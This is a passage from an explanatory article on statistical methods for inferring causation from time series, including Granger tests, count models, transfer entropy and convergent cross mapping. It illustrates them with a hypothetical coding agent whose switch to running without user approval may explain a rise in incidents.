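To test whether Y also helps predict X, the analyst would write a similar equation for X and check whether past incidents improve forecasts of the share of sessions without approval. The two equations form a vector autoregression, in which the past of every series can help predict every other series. If both tests are positive, the relationship is what Granger called feedback. Feedback would make sense here, since users might switch approval back on after a week with many incidents.

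Adding more series can protect against some misleading results, but it changes what the test means. Suppose the company adds D, the share of users who have received the new default. D affects X the following week, and X affects Y the week after that. Once the equation for Y includes past values of X, past values of D may not improve a forecast one week ahead. D would then fail the test even though it affects Y through X.

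Yuan and Shou explain that Granger causality identifies only direct causes, and that whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the analyst includes. If X were missing from the data, D would become a Granger cause of Y. The manual for Estima's econometrics software warns that, with three or more variables, testing whether one can be left out of a single equation has "little actual meaning" beyond simplifying that equation. To find the effect of D, an analyst has to forecast two weeks ahead as well as one, or follow D's influence through the equation for X.

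### Counts and single events

An ordinary regression assumes the errors are roughly bell-shaped and equally variable from week to week. This assumption is tolerable if the company has about 5 million sessions a week, because rates of 4 to 6 per million then mean 20 to 30 incidents. It is much less reasonable for rare events. The driverless-car series that Abraham and colleagues built from the AI Incident Database has no incidents in 57% of months, and a straight-line forecast for such a series can fall below zero.

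Chamberlain (1982), in *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality*, argued that definitions based on linear predictors are inadequate for discrete data and replaced them with one based on conditional independence. Under his definition, X does not cause Y if, once we know the past of Y, also knowing the past of X does not change the probability of any value of Y. The definition therefore covers changes in the spread of Y as well as its average, and it works for whole numbers.

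For incident counts, the usual starting point is a Poisson autoregression. It predicts the count directly and includes exposure in the equation:

ln(expected incidents) = ln(sessions) + c + terms for past incidents + a₁Xₜ₋₁ + a₂Xₜ₋₂

Since the equation predicts a logarithm, the expected count is always positive and the effects multiply. If a₁ and a₂ added up to 0.02, a 20-point rise in X would multiply the expected count by about 1.5, for example from 4 incidents per million sessions to 6. The Granger test again compares the equation with and without the past of X, but it uses a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the observed counts are under the equation that includes it.

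A Poisson model assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. Incidents often vary more than this, for example because one faulty update breaks many sessions at once. A negative binomial model allows for the extra variation by adding a term:

variance = mean + k × mean²

*The limitations of non-mechanistic methods for characterizing pathogen-pathogen interactions* (Kramer, Pirikahu and colleagues, 2026) used this formula to simulate weekly reports of respiratory infections, with k at 0.04 for influenza. With the same k and an average of 25 incidents a week, the variance would be 25 + 0.04 × 625 = 50, double what a Poisson model assumes. Ignoring the extra variance would make the evidence look about twice as strong as it is. For example, a likelihood-ratio statistic of 8 would pass the 5% threshold of about 6, but correcting for the extra variance would reduce it to about 4, below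 the threshold.

Weekly totals also omit the time of each incident. A Hawkes model uses these times, describing the incident rate at every moment as a baseline plus contributions from earlier events, which usually fade. Suppose one customer normally has 0.1 incidents a day. Each time a user there switches off approval, the rate rises by 0.2 a day, and this increase halves every two days as the user learns what the agent tends to get wrong. Each switch then adds about 0.6 expected incidents over the following weeks. In this model, switching off approval Granger-causes incidents if its contribution is not zero. The survey *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (2023) lists several methods for learning Granger causality from event sequences with Hawkes models, including one for relationships that change over time.

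The company could fit such a model because its logs record when users change their settings and when files disappear. Outsiders rarely have these times, and can't get them from a news database that gives only the month of an incident. Even with precise times, the model may omit a cause, since users may switch off approval just as they start a riskier project.

### Transfer entropy

The equations above all assume a shape for the relationship between X and Y, and they can miss a relationship that has a different shape. Suppose incidents are most common when X is very low or very high, because nobody catches the agent's mistakes when there is hardly any approval, and users see so many prompts that they stop reading them when everything needs approval. A straight line fitted to such data could be flat, so a linear Granger test might find no relationship.

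Transfer entropy avoids choosing a shape. It builds on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin and 0 for something already certain. The transfer entropy from X to Y is the amount by which the past of X reduces uncertainty about Y, once the past of Y is known:

TE = H(Yₜ | past of Y) − H(Yₜ | past of Y and past of X)

H is the entropy, or uncertainty, that remains given the information after the bar. Suppose each week of Y is equally likely to be good or bad, and past weeks of Y don't help predict the next. The uncertainty is then 1 bit. Suppose also that X is high in half of the weeks, and that 75% of the weeks after a high X are bad, compared with 25% of the weeks after a low X. Knowing last week's X lowers the uncertainty to about 0.81 bits, so the transfer entropy is about 0.19 bits.

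Barnett, Barrett and Seth showed in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that the two methods measure the same thing when the variables follow a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with transfer entropy equal to half the log ratio of error variances. The log ratio of 0.105 from the F-test example would correspond to about 0.05 in natural units, or 0.08 bits. Transfer entropy therefore has no advantage over a linear test when the relationship is linear and Gaussian, and it has the same problems with omitted causes.

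It also needs far more data. Suppose the analyst sorts X and Y into low, medium and high and uses two lags of each. There are then 3⁴ = 81 possible histories and only 102 weeks of data, so each history would occur little more than once on average, which is too rarely to estimate the probability of a bad week after it. Better estimators avoid such crude sorting, but Suzuki, Yamamichi and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in causal discovery methods for ecological time series*, say that accurate estimates with several variables typically need several hundred points or more. They cite a test with 76 variables in which performance improved markedly as the series grew from 3,000 to 30,000 points.

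To check whether a transfer entropy is larger than chance would produce, analysts usually compare it with results from surrogate series, artificial data that keep chosen features of the original series but break its link with the other. Yuan and Shou note that the common surrogates test whether X and Y are independent, whereas a Granger test examines whether X adds information about Y beyond Y's own past. Newer procedures address this mismatch, but two years of weekly data is still too little for most uses of transfer entropy.

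### Effects faster than the data

Harm that follows within minutes is hard for a Granger test to detect even in weekly data, and much of the public data on AI use is monthly. To see how much of the connection the test loses, suppose that today's incident rate depends only on yesterday's X, and that X varies from day to day without any pattern. In a 30-day month, 29 of the 30 relevant values of X fall in the same month as the incidents, and only one comes from the month before. Data from earlier months could therefore explain at most 1/30, or about 3%, of the variation in the monthly incident rate. With weekly data, the limit is 1/7, or about 14%.

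Because of this difference, an analyst who wanted an 80% chance of detecting the effect would need, by a standard calculation, roughly 20 years of monthly data in the best case but about one year of weekly data. With daily data, the effect would be obvious within days. The analyst would need less data when X persists from one month to the next, as it usually does.

Granger recognised the problem in 1969. If X affects Y one time step later but an analyst samples only every second step, the two can appear to move together at the same instant. He called this apparent instantaneous causality and suggested that it often arises from slow recording or a missing variable. He also noted that long sampling periods can make a one-way effect look like feedback. An analyst could add the current value of X to the equation for Y, but the fit would improve whether X affected Y, Y affected X or something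 else affected both during the month.

Processing the data can cause similar trouble. Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2016) study how noise, filtering and subsampling affect Granger causality. For example, a dashboard might filter X by smoothing it with an average centred on each week. If the value for week 60 includes data from weeks 61 and 62, the test uses future data as if it were past data. The company should run the test on raw daily logs, or at least use averages that include only current and past values.

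### When the result bears on an intervention

Under some conditions, a coefficient from a Granger regression measures the effect of changing X. *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models* (Eichler and Didelez, 2012) gives such conditions for stationary series. It examines when data recorded without any intervention can be used to determine the average value of Y some weeks after someone sets X to a chosen level.

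Eichler and Didelez's main requirement is a version of the back-door criterion, a rule for deciding which variables an analyst must account for. Given the histories of the measured series, the distribution of later values of Y must be the same whether X reached its current level by itself or someone set it there. If the harder jobs that arrived with a new model raise both X and Y, the requirement fails unless the measured series capture how hard the jobs are. An F-test can't show that the analyst has considered every relevant influence, measured or not. Eichler and Didelez stress that choosing which influences to consider has to draw on background knowledge.

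If the requirement holds and the relationships are linear with Gaussian errors, the calculation is straightforward. Suppose the unrestricted equation for the coding agent is

Yₜ = 0.7 + 0.2Yₜ₋₁ + 0.1Yₜ₋₂ + 0.04Xₜ₋₁ + 0.03Xₜ₋₂ + error

and that 90% of any change in X carries over to the next week. Raising X by 10 percentage points in a single week would then raise Y by 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 incidents per million sessions one week later. Two weeks later there are three contributions:

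- the original rise in X, at the second lag: 0.03 × 10 = 0.30
- the 9 points of X that carried over: 0.04 × 9 = 0.36
- the rise in Y that carried over: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

The total effect after two weeks is 0.74. If the company instead raised X by 20 points and kept it there, Y would eventually settle 2 incidents per million sessions higher, equal to the increase in the example. The regression would produce the same numbers if harder jobs had caused the whole increase, but the numbers would then be useful only for forecasting.

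White, Chalak and Lu reach a related conclusion in *Linking Granger Causality and the Pearl Causal Model with Settable Systems* (2011). The paper shows how Granger causality and the interventions studied by the computer scientist Judea Pearl both relate to a common idea of direct causality, though economists had often treated them as different kinds of concept. It also explains how to use Granger tests to look for direct causality. The key condition is conditional exogeneity, which means that X carries no information about the unmeasured influences on Y once the analyst accounts for the measured histories. A positive test may indicate a direct effect of X or a failure of this condition.

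Weekly data on the coding agent would probably violate these conditions even without a hidden common driver. Eichler and Didelez assume that an intervention doesn't affect the other series within the same time step, but many of the agent's mistakes would occur in the same week as the change in X.

How the company changes X also matters. Hendry describes a property called super exogeneity, which requires, among other things, that the relationship between two variables stay the same when the process generating the first one changes. Before week 60, users had to choose to run without approval, and many of them may have been experienced enough to do it safely. The new default also moved beginners into that mode. A coefficient estimated from the earlier weeks would describe users who chose that mode, and could badly underestimate the harm to people who never changed the setting.

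## How does convergent cross mapping work?

A Granger test checks whether the history of X supplies information about Y that is available nowhere else. In *Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems* (2012), Sugihara, May and colleagues argued that in some systems X drives Y but its history supplies no such information. For these systems they proposed convergent cross mapping (CCM), which checks whether the history of Y contains information about X.

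### When the effect already records its cause

The problem arises in deterministic systems, where the present state fixes the next one and chance plays no part. The main example in the 2012 paper is a pair of species whose populations, X and Y, lie between 0 and 1:

X(t+1) = X(t) × [3.8 − 3.8X(t) − 0.02Y(t)]

Y(t+1) = Y(t) × [3.5 − 3.5Y(t) − 0.1X(t)]

Crowding limits each species' growth, and each species slightly suppresses the other. X suppresses Y more strongly (0.1) than Y suppresses X (0.02).

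Suppose X starts at 0.4 and Y at 0.2. The second equation then gives 0.552 as the next value of Y. Someone who knows the equations but sees only the two values of Y can work backwards to X:

- growth of Y: 0.552 ÷ 0.2 = 2.76
- growth without X: 3.5 − 3.5 × 0.2 = 2.8
- X = (2.8 − 2.76) ÷ 0.1 = 0.4

Two successive values of Y therefore determine X exactly, which is enough to calculate the next value of Y. The past of Y already gives perfect forecasts, so adding the past of X can't improve them. Under Granger's definition, X would not cause Y, even though changing X would change Y. Sugihara and colleagues call such a system non-separable, because leaving X out of the data doesn't remove the information about X.

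In practice a Granger test can still succeed here, because a linear equation can't reproduce these curved relationships and so leaves forecast errors that the other series may reduce. Sugihara and colleagues report in *Supplementary Materials for Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems* (2012) that with 300 time steps, the standard test detected the effect of X on Y but missed the weaker effect of Y on X. With 3,000 steps it detected both, but it used 23 lags of each species to approximate equations that contain only one lag of each.

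Correlation does worse. The correlation between the two species over 1,000 steps was 0.005, because they rose and fell together for a while, then moved in opposite directions, then showed no pattern.

### Rebuilding a system from one series

CCM relies on a theorem that the mathematician Floris Takens published in 1981. A swing illustrates the idea. One photograph of the swing at the bottom of its arc doesn't show whether it is moving forwards or backwards, but two photographs taken a moment apart do. The swing's position and velocity determine what it will do next, so two measurements of position can replace one of position and one of velocity.

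Takens' theorem extends this to more complicated deterministic systems. Many of them settle onto an attractor, a set of states that the system keeps returning close to. Yuan and Shou compare the system to an ant crawling all over a doughnut while an observer records only its distance from where it started. Many places on the doughnut are the same distance from that point, but the current distance and enough earlier ones together will almost always identify where the ant is.

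The variable Z in the Lorenz system, a well-known set of three chaotic equations, is one exception. The system's attractor has two symmetrical halves, and Z behaves the same way in both, so you can't tell from its history which half the system is in.

The list of current and earlier values is a delay vector:

y(t) = [Y(t), Y(t − τ), Y(t − 2τ), …, Y(t − (E − 1)τ)]

The embedding dimension, E, is the number of values in each delay vector, and τ is the spacing between them. With weekly data, E = 3 and τ = 1, each vector contains the values for this week, last week and the week before. Each vector is a point in a space with E dimensions, and together the points form a reconstruction of the attractor, written M_Y. If the attractor has d dimensions, 2d + 1 values are enough, so an attractor shaped like the surface of a doughnut, which has two dimensions, needs at most five.

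If X drives Y, then X belongs to the system that M_Y reconstructs, and an analyst can recover X from the history of Y. If Y has no effect on X, the history of X reconstructs a system that doesn't include Y. Recovering X from Y is therefore evidence that X drives Y, whereas a Granger test for the same effect uses the history of X to help predict Y.

Sugihara and colleagues illustrate this with fish and weather. Weather affects fish populations, so we can infer past weather from a record of fish numbers, but we can't fully infer fish numbers from a weather record because they also depend on other things. The two-species equations have the same asymmetry. If we replace 0.02 with zero, Y disappears from the equation for X, so we can't recover Y by rearranging that equation.

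If an analyst could work out the coding agent's share of sessions without approval from its incident rate alone, that would be evidence that the share drives the incident rate.

### From neighbours to an estimate

Suppose ecologists have monthly records of a lake's water temperature X and fish catch Y, and want to know whether temperature affects the catch. They hide the temperature for one month and try to estimate it from the catches.

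They first choose E and τ. E is often the value that gives the best forecasts of Y from its own past, and τ is usually one time step. Suppose they choose E = 2 and τ = 1. The catch was 50 tonnes in the hidden month and 40 tonnes the month before, so the delay vector is (50, 40).

Next they search the rest of the record for the E + 1 most similar delay vectors. Here that means three, the smallest number of points that can surround another point on a flat surface. They look up the temperature in each of those months and give the closest matches the most weight:

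| Neighbour | Distance from (50, 40) | Temperature | e^(−distance ÷ smallest distance) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (51, 40) | 1 | 10°C | 0.368 | 0.67 |
| (50, 42) | 2 | 14°C | 0.135 | 0.24 |
| (53, 40) | 3 | 20°C | 0.050 | 0.09 |

Each weight is the number in the fourth column divided by the column's total, 0.553. The estimate is the weighted average of the three temperatures:

0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 14 + 0.09 × 20 = about 11.9°C

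In general notation, the estimate of X(t) from M_Y is the sum of wᵢX(tᵢ), where tᵢ is the time of neighbour i and wᵢ is its weight. The ecologists repeat the calculation for every month, each time excluding delay vectors that contain the hidden month's catch. The cross-map skill, ρ, is the correlation between the true and estimated temperatures.

High skill alone isn't enough to infer causation, so Sugihara and colleagues repeat the procedure with libraries of different sizes. The library is the set of delay vectors in which they look for neighbours, and L is its length. If temperature drives the catch, a longer library fills in the attractor, so the nearest neighbours get closer and the estimates improve. With perfect data ρ would approach 1, but noise makes it level off below that. They call this improvement convergence, which gives the method its name. If X and Y merely move together,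 Y may still give rough estimates of X, but they expect those estimates to stop improving as the library grows.

Finally, the ecologists check whether chance or the seasons could produce the same skill. If the catch has a yearly cycle, it can be used to roughly estimate the month, and the month alone predicts the temperature fairly well. So they create surrogate temperature series that keep the seasonal pattern but break any other link with the catch. If the real series gives a higher skill than each of 19 surrogates, the p-value is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%.

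The researchers then try to recover the catch from the temperature. If their skill increases only when they recover the temperature from the catch, they conclude that temperature drives the catch and not the reverse.

### What the method recovers

Sugihara and colleagues tested CCM on a one-way version of the two-species equations, in which X affects Y with a strength of 0.32 and Y has no effect on X. McCracken and Weigel (2014), in *Convergent cross-mapping and pairwise asymmetric inference*, repeated this test with 1,000 time steps. CCM correctly indicated that X affects Y and not the reverse. The squared correlation between true and estimated values was about 0.97 when they estimated X from Y, and about 0.11 when they estimated Y from X.

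In the two-way version, skill increased with library length in both directions. It increased faster for X than for Y, which fits X's larger effect on Y. Sugihara and colleagues suggest that, other things being equal, relative skill can indicate which effect is stronger.

They also analysed Californian catches of sardines and anchovies from 1928 to 2006. They could recover sea temperature from the catch of either species, but couldn't recover either catch from temperature. They concluded that temperature weakly drives both species. A standard Granger test on the same data instead indicated that sardines influence sea temperature, which can't be right.

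The fish result is less secure than the two-equation result because nobody knows the true system behind the fish data. The temperature series was also a three-year running average, so neighbouring years shared much of their data. But the result's direction is at least sensible, and Sugihara and colleagues obtained a similar result from surveys of fish eggs and larvae, which don't depend on how much people fish.

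### Delays and indirect causes

The basic procedure estimates X at the time of the latest value of Y. *Distinguishing time-delayed causal interactions using convergent cross mapping* (Ye, Deyle and colleagues, 2015) extends it to earlier and later values of X. The extended method estimates X(t + l) from the delay vector y(t) for a range of lags l and finds the lag with the highest skill. If X drives Y, the best lag should be zero or negative, because Y contains information about past values of X. A positive best lag means that the history of Y is most informative about future values of X, which suggests that Y comes first. This can help when a driver is so strong that the two series synchronize and the basic method wrongly indicates influence in both directions.

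Ye and colleagues applied the extension to a laboratory experiment in which one single-celled organism, *Didinium*, eats another, *Paramecium*. Researchers had counted both every 12 hours. The prey's history best recovered the number of predators 12 hours earlier, while the predators' history best recovered the number of prey two days earlier. This makes biological sense, since a predator reduces the number of prey as soon as it eats but takes time to turn food into offspring.

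A delay vector spans several time steps, and Ye and colleagues explain that any best lag within that span is consistent with an immediate effect. With E = 3 and τ = 1, the span runs from −2 to 0. The four-step lag for the predators falls outside it and is therefore evidence of a real delay, but the one-step lag for the prey falls within it and could reflect an immediate effect.

The same rule weakens their finding that sea temperature affects algae off a Californian pier with a lag of three weeks. They used weekly data and E = 4, so the span runs from −3 to 0 and the effect could be immediate. In the coding-agent example, with weekly data and E = 3, a best lag of −6 would suggest that incidents respond about six weeks after a change in approval, but we could infer little about the delay from a best lag of −2.

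A one-step Granger test that includes X may miss an indirect cause such as D, the share of users who have received the new default, because D affects Y only through X. CCM may detect the effect of D whether or not X is in the data, because the history of Y can contain a record of both. This would help a company deciding whether to reverse the default, since the effect it cares about runs through X.

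An analyst can compare lags to separate direct from indirect effects. Ye and colleagues simulated a chain of four species in which each affects the next. The best lag was about −2 for neighbouring species, −4 for species two links apart and −6 for the first and last. Skill also fell along the chain, but it varied more than the best lag did when they changed the coefficients, so they consider it the less reliable guide. Suzuki and colleagues describe an alternative, partial cross mapping, which adjusts for the species in between the way a partial correlation adjusts for a third variable.

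### How much depends on the settings

CCM doesn't require an equation, but the analyst has to choose E, τ, the type of surrogate, the range of library lengths and a rule for deciding whether skill has increased. Suzuki and colleagues warn that results often change with these choices, which leaves room to select a convenient answer. Yuan and Shou ran two versions of the method on the same simulated data. The versions differed only in how they tested whether skill grew with the library, and they led to different conclusions in some cases.

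The predator–prey experiment shows how the choice of lag can change the interpretation. Sugihara and colleagues recovered only same-time values, found higher skill in recovering the predators' values, and concluded that predators affect prey more than prey affect predators. When Ye and colleagues used the best lag in each direction, the two skills were roughly equal.

A small change in the system can matter as much as a change in the settings. In *Inferring Causality from Noisy Time Series Data*, Mønster, Fusaroli and colleagues simulated two species in which X affects Y but Y never affects X. When the strength of the effect was 0.1, skill for X rose towards 0.89 while skill for Y fluctuated around 0.36 without rising, which correctly indicates a one-way effect. At a strength of 0.2, both skills quickly approached 1, and with libraries shorter than about 100 points, skill was higher for Y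 than for X, so ranking the two would have given the wrong direction.

Mønster and colleagues traced the error to Y, which had become nearly periodic. Its values fell into a few narrow bands that almost any delay vector could identify. Plotting skill against library length would have helped reveal the problem, because skill started high and barely increased. Analysts should also choose the settings before looking at the results, then report how the results change under other settings.

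### A disagreement about what "driving" means

McCracken and Weigel raise a more basic objection. They tested CCM on simple systems in which the driver seems obvious and found that CCM sometimes identified the other variable as the driver.

One of these was an electrical circuit with a resistor, a coil and a power source whose voltage rises and falls in a regular wave. Changing the voltage changes the current, so most people would say that voltage drives current. McCracken and Weigel estimated each variable from the other and calculated the squared correlation between the estimates and the actual values. They treated the variable with the higher squared correlation as the driver. This was the voltage at some frequencies and the current at others. The simulation contained no random noise, so noise can't explain the reversal.

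The two squared correlations differed by at most about 0.0015. They were nearly equal because, once the circuit has settled, voltage and current are waves with the same frequency, so the recent history of one is enough to determine the other. Sugihara and colleagues infer one-way influence from convergence in only one direction, not from a small difference in skill. Here, that rule would probably indicate influence in both directions, which would also be wrong because the current has no effect on the power source.

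Another example from McCracken and Weigel is weaker because its data are not a time series. They used the altitude and average temperature of 349 places in Germany, and CCM suggested that temperature drives altitude. A delay vector made from these data depends on the order in which the places were listed, so Takens' theorem does not apply.

McCracken and Weigel's most important argument is a thought experiment. One person sets the voltage in a circuit and measures the current, while another sets the current and measures the voltage. Each is right about which variable they controlled, but a third person who receives both sets of recordings without knowing how they were made may be unable to tell the experiments apart. McCracken and Weigel propose a modified method, pairwise asymmetric inference, which gave the expected driver in all their examples, but they acknowledge that it may not solve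 this problem either.

The thought experiment matters for the coding agent because the company knows that it changed the default in week 60 and that no rise in incidents forced the change. Someone with only the weekly values of X and Y doesn't know this and can't learn it from CCM.

### Do AI incidents revisit their earlier states?

CCM works best when a few variables largely determine what happens next and the system keeps returning to similar states. Some feedback loops around AI systems might behave like this. After an agent deletes important files, users may go back to requiring approval for its actions. Incidents then fall, users get tired of the prompts and turn them off, and incidents rise again. This cycle resembles that of predators and prey, and the history of incidents could contain information about when approval was required.

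Attackers and safeguards might form another loop. Attackers find a way around a filter, the developer blocks it, and successful attacks fall until the attackers find another way. A company could create a third loop if it hires human reviewers after a month with many incidents and cuts them after several months with few.

CCM could detect such a loop only if the loop repeated many times under similar rules and accounted for much of the variation in incidents. That seems unlikely over several years, because new models and new kinds of use change the rules. The state of the industry in late 2026 has no close neighbours in 2024. Detection might be more plausible within one company that has daily data, over a few months when the model and the product change little.

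Random variation would still be a serious problem. With 5 million sessions a week and a true rate of 5 incidents per million, chance typically moves the invented company's weekly rate by about 1 per million, so two weeks with the same underlying risk would typically differ by about 1.4 per million. The increase that the company wants to explain is only 2 per million. Each week's nearest neighbours, and therefore the estimates of X, would depend heavily on chance. With 500 million sessions a week, the typical difference would shrink to about 0.14 per million, which would be much more manageable.

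Rare events cause a worse problem. In the news-based driverless-car series, where 57% of the 128 months are empty, about 23 of the 126 delay vectors with E = 3 would be (0, 0, 0) if empty months fell at random. The distance between any two of these vectors is zero, and the standard weights require dividing by the smallest distance. Software can avoid dividing by zero by adding a tiny number, as Mønster and colleagues do, but the estimate of X is then an average over whichever empty months the program happens to select.

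Growth can also produce the opposite error, in which CCM detects a causal link that doesn't exist. Yuan and Shou give the example of two unrelated series, one a wavy line that keeps rising and the other a smooth curve. The date can be inferred from the history of the rising series, and the value of the curve can be inferred from the date, so CCM indicates a causal link. Yuan and Shou suspect that this error explains some early published results.

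The coding-agent data would have this problem. To simplify, suppose X jumps from 30% to 50% in week 60, Y jumps from 4 to 6 in week 66, and neither varies otherwise. An analyst could estimate X for each week by averaging it over all weeks with the same Y:

- weeks 1 to 65: an estimate of about 32%
- weeks 66 to 104: an estimate of 50%

The correlation between these estimates and the true values is about 0.89, whatever caused the increase in incidents. If the company's office rent also jumped in week 60, the analyst could estimate the rent from the incident rate equally well.

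Checking for convergence might not expose the mistake. With a library of only four weeks, the three nearest neighbours will often include weeks from both before and after the jump, so the estimates are poor. A longer library contains enough weeks from each period, so skill increases even if X has no effect on Y. Common surrogates may not help either, because they assume the series are stationary.

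One remedy is to analyse changes from one period to the next, as Sugihara and colleagues did with the fish catches. For the coding agent, that would leave little to analyse, because X would have one large change and the changes in Y would be mostly noise.

Regular cycles can mislead in a similar way. Yuan and Shou show that CCM can indicate a false link if the period of one series is a whole multiple of the period of the other. Suppose incidents follow a 28-day billing cycle and unapproved agent use follows the 7-day week. Each day of the billing cycle always falls on the same day of the week, so an analyst could recover the weekly pattern of use from the incidents. Surrogates that keep the weekly pattern would guard against this.

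Suzuki and colleagues recommend CCM when the influence comes from a deterministic, nonlinear driver, and Granger methods when random changes transmit the influence. Most incident series are probably closer to the second case. Before running CCM, the company could remove the trend and the weekly cycle from Y and check whether similar past weeks help predict Y's next values. If they don't, the incident rate shows no evidence of an attractor to reconstruct, and a high cross-map skill would more likely come from a trend or a cycle than from an effect of X.

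## Can the tests tell a cause from a hidden common driver?

So far the running example has had one main rival explanation, the stronger model released in week 58. A real company would face several at once. The table lists five kinds of change that could affect both AI use and the number of recorded incidents.

| Driver | Possible effect on use | Possible effect on recorded incidents | What an analyst can measure |
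|---|---|---|---|
| Model release | Users trust the new model and stop approving its actions | Users give it harder jobs on more important systems | The date, but rarely how much harder the jobs became |
| Price cut | People run more and longer sessions | Longer sessions leave more room for error | List prices, but not private discounts |
| Media attention | Coverage attracts some users and frightens others | More people recognise and report incidents | Numbers of articles and web searches |
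| New user groups | Beginners keep whatever settings they are given | Beginners may have no backups | Account ages, which only the developer has |
| New law | Firms restrict what agents may do | Firms must report incidents they used to keep private | The date it takes effect, but not when each firm complied |

Most release dates are public, but a date doesn't measure the size of a change. An analyst who marks release weeks with a 1 and all other weeks with a 0 treats a minor update like a major one. Dividing incidents by sessions doesn't correct for who runs the sessions or what they use the agent for.

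### How a hidden driver passes a Granger test

Let Z be the amount of release activity in a week, compared with an average week. Suppose it affects X, the share of sessions without approval, one week later, and Y, the incident rate, two weeks later:

X(t) = Z(t − 1) + e(t)

Y(t) = Z(t − 2) + u(t)

X and Y are deviations from their averages, in arbitrary units. Z, e and u are unrelated random noise, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. X doesn't appear in the equation for Y, so the company could set X to any level without changing Y.

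An analyst who doesn't have Z first forecasts Y from its own past. This week's Y depends on release activity two weeks ago and on new noise. Past values of Y reflect only earlier releases, so they don't improve the forecast. The best forecast is Y's average, and the variance of its error is 1 + 1 = 2.

The analyst then adds last week's X, which equals Z(t − 2) + e(t − 1). It contains the same release activity that affects this week's Y, mixed with an equal amount of noise, so the best forecast is now half of last week's X. The error is

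½Z(t − 2) − ½e(t − 1) + u(t)

and its variance is ¼ + ¼ + 1 = 1.5.

Past values of X reduce the error variance by a quarter, so X Granger-causes Y. With 102 weeks and two lags, the F statistic would usually exceed 10, far above the threshold of about 3.1. Past values of Y don't help forecast X, so the two tests together would suggest a one-way effect from X to Y. More data would only make this false result look more certain. Testing the forecasts on new data wouldn't expose the error either, because X does improve them.

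Including Z removes the result. Once the analyst knows Z(t − 2), the only remaining error is u(t), with a variance of 1, and X can't reduce it.

The false link also disappears if Z affects both series after one week. This week's Y then depends on last week's release activity, which first appears in this week's X, so past values of X don't help predict Y. Suzuki and colleagues state this as a general rule for hidden drivers with equal delays, but it holds only if Z doesn't depend on its own past. Suppose that 90% of each week's release activity carries over to the next, while its variance stays at 1. X and Y are then two noisy readings of the same slowly changing quantity, and their past values together give a better estimate of it than either series alone. Adding the past of X reduces the prediction error variance for Y from about 1.44 to 1.36, and adding the past of Y does the same for X.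 The tests would indicate feedback between two series that have no effect on each other. Price, media attention and the mix of users all change slowly, so equal delays rarely prevent false links in practice.

A hidden driver can also conceal a real effect. Suppose that running without approval does cause incidents, but each release also makes the agent safer:

Y(t) = X(t − 1) − 2Z(t − 2) + u(t)

Raising X by 1 raises Y by 1 a week later. But X tends to be high after releases, when the agent has just become safer, and with these numbers the two effects on Y cancel exactly. The correlation between Y and the previous week's X is zero, and a Granger test does not detect X's effect.

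### Adding the driver to the data

Economists met this problem early, in a dispute over whether the money supply drives the economy. In 1972 Christopher Sims applied his own version of Granger's test to postwar American data. He found that past values of the money supply helped predict national income, but past income did not help predict the money supply. This seemed to support the monetarists, who held that changes in the money supply cause booms and recessions.

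Sims returned to the question in 1980 with a vector autoregression of money, prices and industrial production. Unexpected changes in money again seemed to account for much of the later change in production. When Sims added a short-term interest rate, most of that contribution disappeared. Interest rates tended to rise before money and production fell, so whatever moved interest rates might also have been driving money and production.

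The economist Bennett McCallum replied that a central bank may conduct policy by setting interest rates. An unexpected change in the rate would then be a change in monetary policy, and including the rate in the regression would hide the effect of policy instead of removing a rival explanation. The regression is the same under either interpretation, so the disagreement was about how central banks work.

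If the coding agent does more damage without approval because it runs more commands, an analyst who includes commands per session in the test could hide a real effect in the same way. The analyst should add variables that could influence both X and Y and leave out those through which X affects Y.

An imperfect measure of the driver removes only part of the false link. In the release example, suppose the analyst doesn't have Z but has a count of news articles that equals Z plus noise with a variance of 1. With this count in the equation, the error variance for Y is 1.5. Adding X reduces it to about 1.33, so with enough data X still passes the test.

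The data also limit how many drivers the analyst can include. Five drivers with two lags each would add ten coefficients to the equation's existing five, and the company has only 102 usable weeks. To read the result causally, the analyst must assume that the equation includes every important common driver, at the right lags and with little measurement error.

### Shared drivers in convergent cross mapping

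CCM is supposed to avoid mistaking a shared driver for a causal link. For example, two species of fish, X and Y, might not affect each other but respond to the same water temperature. The history of Y then reflects temperature and the births and deaths of Y, but not those of X. An analyst can therefore use Y to recover only the part of X that temperature explains, and cross-map skill should stop rising as the library grows.

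This reasoning requires X to have substantial dynamics of its own. If temperature controls X so tightly that X is almost a copy of it, any series that reflects temperature also reflects X. Cross mapping can then recover two series from each other if both respond strongly to the same driver.

The same thing can happen when one series drives another so strongly that the two synchronise. Ye and colleagues proposed checking which lag gives the highest skill, partly to handle such cases. Yuan and Shou call this check "not foolproof" and show cases where it fails.

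The check would not help in the release example. Z(t − 2) affects X in week t − 1 and Y in week t, so the history of Y is best at recovering the previous week's X. An analyst would expect the same lag if X drove Y.

Cobey and Baskerville (2016), in *Limits to Causal Inference with State-Space Reconstruction for Infectious Disease*, tested CCM on two simulated disease strains with a shared driver, seasonal changes in transmission. In some runs, strain 2 suppressed strain 1, but strain 1 never affected strain 2. Each run produced 1,000 years of monthly case numbers without measurement error, which is far better data than any real analyst would have.

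Under the usual rule that skill must rise with library length, CCM detected an effect of strain 2 on strain 1 in every run with no such effect. It also often detected an effect in the impossible direction. Both strains responded to the seasons, and strain 2 followed them so closely that it could be recovered from strain 1. Analysing changes from one period to the next made little difference, and surrogate series that kept the seasonal pattern didn't solve the problem. Sampling once a year reduced the false links but hid some real ones.

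The lag rule did much better, though it missed some weak effects and did poorly when the noise was strong. Its rate of false links between two identical, independent strains still reached about 24% in some settings. Cobey and Baskerville then applied the rule to weekly records of six childhood infections in New York City, from various periods between 1906 and 1953. The rule found 6 of the 30 possible effects, including one of polio on mumps, when chance alone would produce one or two, and nobody knows which of the six, if any, are real. Cobey and Baskerville concluded that, except in extreme circumstances, the method could not reliably reveal causes in natural systems.

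### The dispute over influenza and humidity

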